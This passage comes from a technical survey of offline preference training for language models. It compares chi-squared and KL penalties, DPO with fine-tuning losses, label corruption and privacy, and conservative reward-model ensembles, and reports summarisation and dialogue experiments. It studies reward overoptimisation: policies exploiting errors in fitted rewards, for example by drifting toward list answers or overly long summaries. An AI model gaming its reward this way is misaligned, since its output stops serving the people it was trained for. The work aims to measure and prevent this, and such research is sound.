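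The limit of 21 applies to a whole response. A 21-fold increase spread over 53 tokens is about 6% per token. The KL divergence can't exceed log 21, about 3, whereas the smaller of the DPO summarisers that Song and colleagues trained had a KL divergence of 44.9. With this β, an ideal χPO policy only modestly reweights what the reference model already writes. Sampling 21 responses and keeping the best has the same limit on the ratio.

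### The guarantee

Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and |Π| the number of policies that the learner can choose from. (The result extends to infinite classes.) Let V_max bound the difference in βφ(z) between any two responses to a prompt, for every policy in the class. The statistical quantities combine into a single number,

s = V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, for all comparison policies π* at once,

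J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · [s√C* + βC* + s²/β]

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*. This is the main theorem of Huang and colleagues, and no other policy's coverage appears in it.

The term s√C* is the statistical error in estimating how good π* is. The term βC* is the bias from the penalty, which keeps the learner from reaching π* even when the fitted reward is right. The term s²/β is the remaining overoptimisation, the most the learner can lose by exploiting errors in the fitted reward. Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimisation.

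### How the penalty cancels the learned policy's error

In the proof, the trained policy serves as a reward model with implicit reward βφ(π̂/π_ref). Maximising the χPO objective fits this reward to the labels by maximum likelihood. A standard result then bounds the error e on pairs from the reference policy by a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

The trained policy is also the best possible policy for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty, because the link function comes from exactly that condition. Its penalised value is therefore at least as high as that of π*. As in the proof for pessimistic maximum likelihood, the loss against π* is then at most the amount by which the penalised value underrates π*, plus the amount by which it overrates π̂. (The proof measures both relative to the reference policy, since only differences in reward matter.)

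For π*, the reward error contributes √C* · e and the penalty adds a term of order βC*. For the learned policy, the reward error and the penalty have opposite signs. If Ĉ is its coverage coefficient, the overrating is at most

√Ĉ · e − ½βĈ

up to constants. Without a penalty only √Ĉ · e would remain, and it grows without limit as the policy moves away from the data. With the penalty the expression never exceeds e²/(2β), whatever Ĉ is. For example, with e = 0.1 and β = 0.01, it is 0.5 when Ĉ is 100, zero when Ĉ is 400, and −40 when Ĉ is 10,000.

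A KL penalty can't do this. At e = 0.1, the policy above with a coefficient of 2,500 could have a reward error of up to 5, but its KL penalty with β = 0.01 would be only 0.005.

One step in the published proof assumes that the KL divergence never exceeds D_χ². This fails for the policy that always gives the first of the three responses, where the KL divergence is 0.69 and D_χ² is 0.5. Huang and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that the KL divergence is at most twice D_χ², and using this inequality instead changes only a constant.

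### Choosing β without knowing the coverage

The bound is smallest when β is s/√C*, which makes the three terms equal, so they sum to 3s√C*. But the developer can only set β this way if they know the coverage of the policy they hope to match, and nobody knows this for the best policy.

Setting β = s avoids the problem, but the bound then grows in proportion to C* instead of √C*. This loosens the bound only slightly for well-covered policies. When s = 0.01 and C* = 2, the three terms sum to 0.042 with the ideal β and 0.044 with β = s. When C* = 100, they sum to 0.30 and 1.11. With β = s, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy grows like (C*)² instead of C*.

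Developers usually choose β by testing the trained policies, but testing requires new judgements, which a strictly offline learner doesn't have.

In principle, a single β could achieve the better rate against every comparison policy. That β would be set for the coverage of the policy whose true value is highest after subtracting its own bound of order s√C. The trained policy does at least as well as this reduced value, and no other policy has a higher reduced value. Huang and colleagues prove that such a β exists when the policy class comes from a class of reward models, but it depends on the true value and coverage of every policy, and they don't know how to choose it from data.

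### What the guarantee assumes, and how large it is

The policy class must contain the ideal policy for the chosen β. A real network can at best approximate that policy. Each β has a different ideal policy, so the assumption has to hold separately for every value a developer tries.

The limit V_max is also hard to enforce for a language model. A V_max of 2R_max is always large enough for the ideal policy, so in theory the developer could discard every policy that requires a larger value. In practice, this would mean checking every pair of possible responses. The clip in the loss reduces the statistical error, but the bound still includes V_max.

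V_max also limits every ratio in the class to roughly V_max/β, which resembles an all-policy coverage assumption. Huang and colleagues answer that this excludes nothing the learner needs, because the ideal policy obeys the same kind of limit. A proof that used only this limit would also give a weaker result, with a loss that shrinks like n^(−1/3) after balancing terms, rather than the theorem's 1/√n.

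As before, both responses in each comparison must come from the reference policy, and the labels must follow a Bradley–Terry model with one reward. For more general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

The theorem measures coverage by the raw probability ratio. Unlike the bound for pessimistic maximum likelihood, it does not account for what the learner can infer from similar responses. Huang and colleagues say that their proof technique apparently cannot yield the tighter coefficients in some earlier work.

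The constants in χPO's guarantee are large. The explicit version of the tuned bound is 68 · V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(C* log(|Π|/δ)/n). With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C* = 2 and only about 1,100 candidate policies, log(|Π|/δ) is 10 at δ = 0.05, and 300,000 comparisons give a bound of 8.2, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 2 billion comparisons. The theorem is useful for understanding how the loss scales with coverage and data, but not for certifying a particular model.

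Much of the bound's size comes from exp(2R_max), which has the same source as the factor κ in pessimistic maximum likelihood. If R_max rises from 1 to 2 and V_max doubles with it, the same bound requires about 218 times as many comparisons.

### Ratings, smoothing and weaker penalties

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use numerical ratings to add to each comparison an estimate of how much better the winner is. One of their methods assumes that these estimates are right on average and have normally distributed noise. A factor of exp(R_max) · R_max² in its bound on the number of comparisons then falls to R_max² plus the noise variance. With R_max = 5 and a variance of 1, the factor falls from about 3,700 to 26. The paper cites a conjecture that offline learners can't avoid the exponential factor with comparisons alone.

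The basic guarantee of Viano and colleagues still requires all-policy coverage. They prove that adding a chi-squared penalty weakens this requirement to coverage of the best policy, but found that the penalty can make training numerically unstable.

Huang and colleagues had similar trouble. For a whole response, z can be astronomically large or small, and φ contains z itself as well as its logarithm. In their experiments on summarisation, they replaced z + log z with

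z^α + γ log z

and clipped extreme values. Setting α to 1 keeps the chi-squared penalty, while α = ¼ gives a weaker penalty that is easier to optimise. They tested six combinations of β and training length, and their table of settings suggests that five of these used α = ¼. With R_max/β = 20, this raises the limit on the ratio from 21 to 21⁴, or about 194,000. They state that the weaker penalties have similar guarantees with a slower dependence on n, but they don't write out the proof. Most of the evidence that χPO works in practice is therefore evidence for a milder method than the one in the theorem.

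They also analyse a two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, which fits an explicit reward r̂ and then trains a policy to maximise the average of

r̂(x, a) − β · π(a|x) / [π_ref(a|x) + ηπ(a|x)]

The small number η keeps the penalised ratio below 1/η. Since the reward is explicit, the developer can clip it to its known range, so the guarantee no longer depends on V_max. The objective doesn't need a KL term, because the reward doesn't have to be recovered from the policy. The bound gains one term for the limited number of prompts used to train the policy and another for imperfect optimisation. The prompts don't need labels, so a developer can easily add more.

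### Corrupted and private labels

Some labels are wrong by accident or through sabotage, and a developer may add random errors on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts χPO to handle these errors by changing the loss. In the simplest case, it minimises the sum of (p − y)², where p is the policy's implied probability that a response wins, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost.

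The log loss in DPO and χPO penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the square loss does. If a label contradicts a prediction the policy made with 88% confidence, the log loss is 2.1 and the square loss is 0.78. At 99.75% confidence, the log loss is 6.0, but the square loss is still below 1. A few wrong labels therefore influence the fit less under the square loss.

Zhou and colleagues use a standard model of corruption from Huber, in which each label has probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the true preference. For privacy, they use randomised response, which keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, 73% of labels are kept. To correct for the flips, the learner codes the labels as +1 and −1 and multiplies them by c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 2.16 at ε = 1.

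With the ideal β, and leaving out factors that depend on the reward range, the loss against a comparison policy is then at most of the order of

√C* · [c · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α]

Privacy at ε = 1 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 4.7, and at ε = 0.1 by about 400. More data can make up for this, but the corruption term √α doesn't shrink with n, and poor coverage magnifies it. With 1% bad labels, it contributes 0.1√C*. Zhou and colleagues believe a better proof would replace √α with α, which would reduce this to 0.01√C*.

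The formula applies when corruption happens before the random flips. If it happens afterwards, √α becomes √(cα), because the learner's correction also magnifies the corrupted labels. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that later corruption is more harmful, although Zhou and colleagues suspect it is.

Privacy weakens the guarantee less if annotators trust the developer with their raw labels. The developer can then randomise the choice of policy instead of the labels, which also protects the prompts and responses. The factor c becomes 1 + 1/√ε, so at ε = 0.1 it falls from 20 to about 4.2. However, the developer must sample from the whole policy class with probabilities that depend on each policy's fit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't computationally efficient and present the result as a theoretical benchmark.

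Huber's model doesn't require the unusual labels to be mistakes. Suppose a fraction α of annotators have different preferences from the rest, and the developer assigns comparisons to annotators at random. The minority's labels then fit the definition of corruption exactly, and the guarantee limits the loss only under the majority's reward.

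## Chi-squared penalties compared with KL penalties and added fine-tuning losses

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in standard preference training is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the fitted reward. They support this with a small worked example, a proof that builds on it and a test with a language model. Other researchers keep the KL penalty and add either a fine-tuning loss or an explicit uncertainty penalty.

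### Two rewards that fit the data equally well

The example has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless fourth response the rest of the time. One rare response is the best of the four and the other is worthless. The learner has two candidate reward functions, which differ only in which rare response they rate highly.

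With n = 10, there is a 12% chance that none of the ten comparisons includes a rare response. Both candidates then fit the labels equally well, and Huang and colleagues suppose that the learner picks the wrong one. At β = 0.2, the wrong reward leads to these policies:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
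| Good, rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Bad, rare | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Bad, common | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

DPO earns 0.28 less average reward than a policy that always gives the safe response, and χPO earns 0.14 less. No method could learn from these comparisons which rare response is good. But the data cover the safe response well, with a coverage coefficient of 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should come close to matching that policy as n grows.

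The fitted reward is 0.5 higher for the rare bad response than for the safe one. Under the KL penalty, this difference multiplies the odds of the bad response against the safe one by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12, so odds of 1 to 10 under the reference policy become 1.2 to 1. χPO multiplies the same odds by only 2.2.

DPO also gives the safe response less often than the reference policy did, even though the data include that response and its fitted reward is correct. Huang and colleagues connect this with DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses. Because the learner has few reward functions to choose from, it extrapolates strongly to responses outside the data. Raising their probability lowers that of other responses, including the safe one.

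### Why a larger β helps DPO only so far

For general n, the odds of the bad response against the safe one start at 1 to n, and the KL penalty multiplies them by exp(1/(2β)). If β is below 1/(2 log n), the bad response becomes at least as likely as the safe one, and DPO loses about 0.25 or more, however large n is.

A larger β avoids this. With n = 10 and the best β for each method, DPO loses slightly more than χPO (0.16 versus 0.13). With β = 1/log n, DPO's loss falls roughly as 1/√n, to about 0.01 at n = 10,000. The one-prompt example therefore shows only that DPO is sensitive to β.

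To show that no choice of β works, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which both candidate rewards are correct. There the safe response earns a small reward, log 2/(2 log n), and the others earn zero. A policy trained with a large β barely responds to such a small gap, so DPO gives the safe response at most two thirds of the time whenever β is at least 1/(2 log n). DPO therefore does poorly on the first prompt if β is small and on the second if β is large. On the unlucky datasets, DPO's loss can fall no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

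The gap in rates is very large, but the losses can be small. With a million comparisons and the unlucky data, the lowest loss DPO can reach is about 0.0057, while χPO with β = 0.001 loses about 0.00006. Halving DPO's loss would take roughly a trillion comparisons, but few developers would care about a loss of 0.0057 on a scale from 0 to 1. The large losses in this construction come from setting β too low, and a developer who can't test the trained policy can't easily tell when β is too low.

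### Adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO

In 2024 several groups proposed keeping DPO and adding a supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the policy to imitate a chosen set of responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this loss from a contest between the policy and an adversary who picks the reward. The learner chooses the policy π with the highest value of

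minimum over r of [w · A(π, r) + L(r)]

Here L(r) is the average log loss of reward r on the labels. A(π, r) is the average reward of π minus that of a baseline policy, minus β times the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. The weight w sets how much lowering A(π, r) counts, relative to fitting the labels, in the adversary's choice of r.

This is a softer version of the confidence set in pessimistic maximum likelihood. It penalizes the adversary for choosing a reward that fits poorly, rather than excluding every reward that fits worse than some threshold. The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference vector. Unlike the earlier method, this one doesn't require the reward to be linear in known features.

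Liu and colleagues prove that with N comparisons, the loss against any policy π is at most on the order of (K² + 1)/√N, plus a small KL term. The coefficient K compares errors in reward differences under π with the same errors on the data. If the baseline and the data both come from the reference policy, K² is at most the coverage coefficient C^π, and can be much smaller because K includes only errors that some candidate reward function could make.

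Taken at face value, this bound is far tighter than χPO's. In the case with 300,000 comparisons, the bound of Liu and colleagues is about 0.15, while the explicit bound for χPO was 8.2. However, their bound applies to the original form of the contest, which requires searching over policies and running a new search over rewards for each one.

To get something practical, they swap the order, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. For a fixed reward r, the best response is the familiar KL-optimal policy π_r. Its penalised value is β log Z, where Z is the sum that rescales the policy's probabilities to 1. The reward of a baseline response b equals β log[π_r(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)] + β log Z. Subtracting this from the policy's value cancels log Z, which would be hopeless to compute for long text. What remains to minimise, apart from a constant, is

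DPO loss − wβ · average of log π(b|x)

over responses b from the baseline. The second term is a fine-tuning loss. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

They illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the rest is split between a and c, so DPO could give c half the probability even if c is the worst of the three. Adding log π(a) to the objective moves all the probability to a. Changing β wouldn't do this, because β affects how strongly DPO pushes a and b apart, not how it divides probability between a and c.

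The theorem requires only a small weight on the fine-tuning term. In the case above, w is about 0.002, so the term has 0.2% of the greatest weight that DPO can give to a comparison. Liu and colleagues tested the combined loss by retraining two 7-billion-parameter chat models, and report that it beat DPO on data like the training set and on the standard chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

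Related proposals arrive at similar objectives. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) include the value of the best policy under a candidate reward in the loss used to fit that reward. They add this term for offline data, which makes the learner pessimistic, and subtract it when collecting new labels, which makes the learner optimistic. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) derives an added forward KL penalty by considering the worst reward in a set of plausible candidates. The forward KL divergence is the average of log[π_ref(a|x)/π(a|x)] under the reference policy. Up to a constant, it is the fine-tuning loss on the reference model's own responses.

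As a measure of distance, the forward KL divergence hardly increases when coverage is poor. The earlier policy that gave 5% of its probability to a one-in-a-million response has a coverage coefficient of about 2,500 but a forward KL divergence of only 0.05, because the reference policy almost never produces that response. Any protection a fine-tuning loss gives against overrated rare responses must therefore come through the adversary's choice of reward, which is where the swap matters.

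### What goes wrong without convexity

Swapping the order leaves the answer unchanged if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards form a convex class, but the rewards that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't, since the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network of that size.

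In the four-response example, when no comparison includes a rare response, the two candidate rewards have the same log loss. They also have the same fine-tuning loss, because swapping two equally rare responses turns one reward into the other. The combined objective is therefore tied for every weight on the fine-tuning term, and the learner may again choose the wrong reward and the same policy as DPO. Imitating the preferred responses doesn't break the tie either, since neither rare response is among them. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the second prompt added, the method has the same 1/log n limit as DPO.

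The original contest works well in the one-prompt case. The adversary moves second and can make whichever rare response the policy favours the bad one, so the learner favours neither. At β = 0.2, the learner gives the safe response 79% of the time and each rare response 8%, for a loss of 0.026. χPO's loss is much higher, at 0.14, because it applies its pessimism to a single fitted reward and does not account for the alternative.

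A convex class would also fix the fine-tuning version. If the class included the average of the two candidates, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the combined objective would select that average, and the resulting policy would be the same one with a loss of 0.026.

So the failure depends on a class that contains only two rewards and no compromise between them. A large network can presumably represent a compromise between two rewards that the data don't distinguish, even if the class of rewards it can represent is not exactly convex. The counterexample refutes any general guarantee for DPO with a fine-tuning loss, but it is weak evidence that the method fails for language models. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method in their experiment, which compares χPO only with DPO.

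The optimistic version of the objective doesn't need convexity. Huang and colleagues point out that a method that subtracts the fine-tuning term and collects new labels during training has guarantees for general policy classes.

### Fast rates when the KL penalty is part of the goal

The losses discussed so far measure only lost reward, and the penalty matters only as a way to limit them. A developer might also want to stay close to the reference model for its own sake, for example to keep text fluent and varied. The goal is then to maximise the penalised objective, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show that KL regularisation does much better by this standard. They mainly study numerical ratings between 0 and 1, and extend the results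 to comparisons.

Their method needs on the order of 1/(βε) ratings to come within ε of the best penalised value, while Xiong and colleagues needed on the order of 1/ε² for the same goal. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, these are 500 and 10,000, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage.

The improvement comes from the shape of the objective near its maximum. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and when the error in the fitted reward is small, this shortfall grows with the square of the error. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and equally good, but the fitted reward is 0.1 higher for one of them. At β = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.006. If the error is 0.01 instead, the shortfall is 0.00006, a hundred times smaller.

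KL regularisation alone doesn't give the 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage. The method of Zhao and colleagues first fits a reward and then subtracts an uncertainty penalty from it. The penalty on a response is large if two reward functions that nearly agree on the data can still differ on that response. The method then applies the KL formula for the best policy to the penalised reward. An earlier analysis achieved this rate without the uncertainty penalty, but it required coverage of every policy.

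Pessimism matters here because it reduces the coverage the proof requires. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the ideal one and the learned one. Nobody knows which intermediate policy it is, so a learner without pessimism needs coverage of all of them. But if the fitted reward is too low everywhere, the intermediate policies shift away from the responses with the largest errors. Their average squared error is then no larger than the ideal policy's, so coverage of the ideal policy is enough.

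A matching lower bound shows that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. In the worst case, every method needs a number of ratings proportional to the ideal policy's largest probability ratio.

Zhao and colleagues show that with a chi-squared penalty in the objective, the number of ratings required still grows like 1/(βε), but the method needs neither an uncertainty penalty nor any coverage condition. The chi-squared penalty keeps both the ideal policy and the learned one so close to the reference policy that the reward error on the data is enough to bound the shortfall.

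Coverage still matters here, because the coverage coefficient is now part of the goal. A comparison policy with coefficient C has a chi-squared penalty of β(C − 1)/2, so the learned policy can trail it in plain reward by that amount plus the shortfall of order 1/(βn). Choosing β to balance the two terms gives a loss of order √(C/n), as in the theorem for χPO.

The fast rate for KL disappears in the same conversion, because the penalised optimum can fall well short of the best reward. In the four-response example with the correct reward and β = 0.2, the penalised optimum gives the good rare response 53% of the time and earns 0.75, whereas always giving it would earn 1. To reduce the loss of plain reward to ε, a developer would have to lower β roughly in proportion to ε, so 1/(βε) becomes 1/ε² again.

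The two lines of work are therefore compatible. When the goal is reward alone, the KL penalty is a poor substitute for an uncertainty penalty, as Huang and colleagues claim. But it does no harm as a second term, and anyone who also wants to stay close to the reference model can combine it with pessimism and learn faster. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to objectives with a forward KL penalty, again using a pessimistic reward estimate.

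Zhao and colleagues checked their rates on simulated problems and images of handwritten digits, but not on language models. With the KL objective, the shortfall was larger when the data came from a policy with poorer coverage, whereas with the chi-squared objective this difference soon vanished as the sample grew.

### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of online posts. They started from a version of the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b that had already been fine-tuned to write summaries, and trained it on about 93,000 comparisons. They then used GPT-4o to judge the new summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the data.

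| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO. Both methods get their best results in the table there, and their results are indistinguishable. So a developer who had already found good values of β and training time would have gained nothing measurable from χPO.

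χPO's advantage appears when the settings are bad. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, and with β = 0.005 its summaries became nearly worthless. χPO stayed above 50% at that β, although it never did better than 52.8%. It isn't immune to overoptimisation either, since four epochs at β = 0.05 reduced its win rate by 8.5 points.

Two features of the test favour χPO. First, it compares the methods at equal β, where χPO has the stronger penalty, and the χPO policies did stay much closer to the reference model. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, or with larger values of β for DPO, would show how much of the advantage comes from the form of the penalty and how much from its strength. Second, Huang and colleagues searched over four combinations of two extra parameters for χPO and report no matching search for DPO. Choosing the best of four noisy results could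 add a point or two to a win rate, which could explain the difference in the first row but not those further down.

The results agree with the theory on the main point, that a small β does much more harm with a KL penalty than with a chi-squared penalty. They come from one small model on one task, and mostly from the milder link function that χPO needed for stable training. For a developer who can't test policies during training, χPO's tolerance of bad settings matters more than the tie in the first row suggests.

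## Conservative reward-model ensembles

A reward-model ensemble replaces the confidence set of pessimistic maximum likelihood with a handful of trained models. The learner accepts the models' score for a response if they agree and lowers it if they disagree. The method is practical for any developer who can already train a reward model, since it only requires training a few more. But it has no proven guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

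### Building an ensemble and combining the scores

Researchers usually train several reward models on the same comparisons and change only the random seed. Each model starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new output layer that produces a score. The seed determines that layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of whether such ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. They trained every member on all the data, since models trained on less data perform worse.

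During policy training, every reward model in the ensemble scores each response, and a fixed rule turns the scores into one number. Suppose three models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, while response B gets 2.4, 2.1 and 0.0.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.10 | B |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.00 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 0.93 | A |
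| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.84 | 0.43 | A |

The cautious rules avoid a poor response if the third model is right about B, but miss a much better one if the other two are right.

Using the ensemble's minimum score protects the learner as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. This method has no parameter to tune, but the lowest-scoring member determines each response's score, and adding members can lower that score but never raise it. The members are copies of one model, not representatives of different groups of people. The mean isn't conservative, because one member that badly overrates a response can raise it.

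The variance rule needs a weight λ, here 0.5, and the right weight depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every score in the example would quarter the variances, and the rule would then choose B. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the scores, so the last rule would still choose A. The variance rule also has the odd property that raising one member's score lowers the combined score once the member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

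### Putting the scores on a common zero

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and two models can have different constants. If the third model's rewards for this prompt were all 3 higher, its predictions of people's choices would stay the same, but its scores for A and B would be 3.8 and 3.0. The minimum score would become 1.0 for A and 2.1 for B, so the minimum rule would now select B. The variance rule would also change to B, since A would now have the larger spread. B's mean would still be 0.5 higher than A's, because the constant raises both means equally.

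Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty to each reward model's training loss:

η · [r(x, winner) + r(x, loser)]²

with η = 0.01. (The published formula adds the term to a likelihood that training maximises, which would have the opposite effect, but the text makes the intention clear.) The penalty pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero without affecting the gap between them. If the labels imply a gap of 1, the rewards settle near 0.5 and −0.5. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses don't need the penalty, because the ratings already fix the zero.

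The penalty acts only on prompts in the training data, so the members' constants could still differ on new prompts. A more exact remedy is to subtract from each member's score its average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, which cancels the constants whatever they are. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* builds this subtraction into its objective.

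### The first test, with a reward model in place of people

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five reward models on these labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, and used the ensembles to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, although random flips can't represent people who consistently want something else.

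The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. At n = 12,500, the largest value tested, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% when labels were clean, and by about 75% (70% in the abstract) when they were noisy. Neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

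The percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because a percentage change in a reward depends on where its arbitrary zero lies. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the variance rule's choice scored higher under the gold model than a single model's choice on 58.2% of prompts, compared with 57.8% for the plain mean's choice.

Coste and colleagues then trained the policy itself with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this step. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy's final gold score was markedly lower. With the mean, the best weight they tried on noisy labels was 0.1.

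The next table gives win rates against single reward models with noisy labels, in per cent, for the smallest and largest ensembles:

| Optimisation and size of each member | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Averaging alone produces most of the gain in best-of-n sampling, but in PPO the penalty adds another seven or eight points. One likely reason is that PPO can keep moving the policy towards responses on which the ensemble members disagree. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1.

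The results changed little across reasonable values of λ. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member usually added little. Picking the best single model instead would have been hard, because among the five 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

In a longer run of 10,000 PPO steps, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable, so Coste and colleagues suggest that performance would stay near its best however long training continued. Experiments with human labels have been less encouraging.

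### Human labels and separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too alike. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

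They used human labels for three tasks: TL;DR summarisation, assistant dialogue (using data that Bai and colleagues had collected), and news summarisation. In the news task, the reward model judged whether the article supported the policy's summaries.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For TL;DR, the 3-billion-parameter models predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models. But they often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs.

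Single reward models overestimated the reward of the summaries they picked. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the reward improved on average by 2.21 by its own scores, by 1.96 by the scores of other models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 by the scores of models from different runs. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore detects less than half of the overestimation that separate pretraining runs reveal. Continued policy training made the models disagree more, especially with a weak KL penalty.

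Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The table gives best-of-n win rates (%) against the starting policy, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for dialogue. A larger T5 reward model judged the responses.

| Reward | TL;DR, 220 million | TL;DR, 3 billion | Dialogue, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0 | 87.3 | 80.5 |
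| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining seed across ensemble members helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards was the weakest rule overall, although it did slightly better than the mean with the smallest models on TL;DR. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variance between members may be a bigger problem at that size.

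The plain mean of the members' rewards usually performed best or close to it. An ensemble can help without any pessimism, because averaging cancels errors that the members make independently. In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit seems to come from this averaging, as it did for Coste and colleagues.

Policy training was a harder test for the ensembles. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, the policy trained on the mean of five pretraining seeds had an average reward of 1.75, as scored by the judge, at a KL weight of 0.05. Halving the weight lowered the reward to 1.22. For single models, the same change lowered it from 1.03 to −0.35. The ensemble therefore made overoptimisation much milder, but the policy still got worse when the KL penalty was weaker. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensemble's reward kept rising as the KL weight fell.

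Those scores may also be too high, since the judge was trained on the same labels as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the largest comparisons with PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't trained on the reward data. The ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimisation in policy training than the T5 judge's had.

### Errors that every member shares

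Disagreement among ensemble members can expose an error only if some members don't make it. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds to look for behaviors that policies learned during training but that were rare in the preference data.

In the dialogue task, the policy learned to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, so the labels didn't favour them. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of its five members when each was used alone. In TL;DR, summaries became twice as long, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. The passages copied from the original post also doubled in length.

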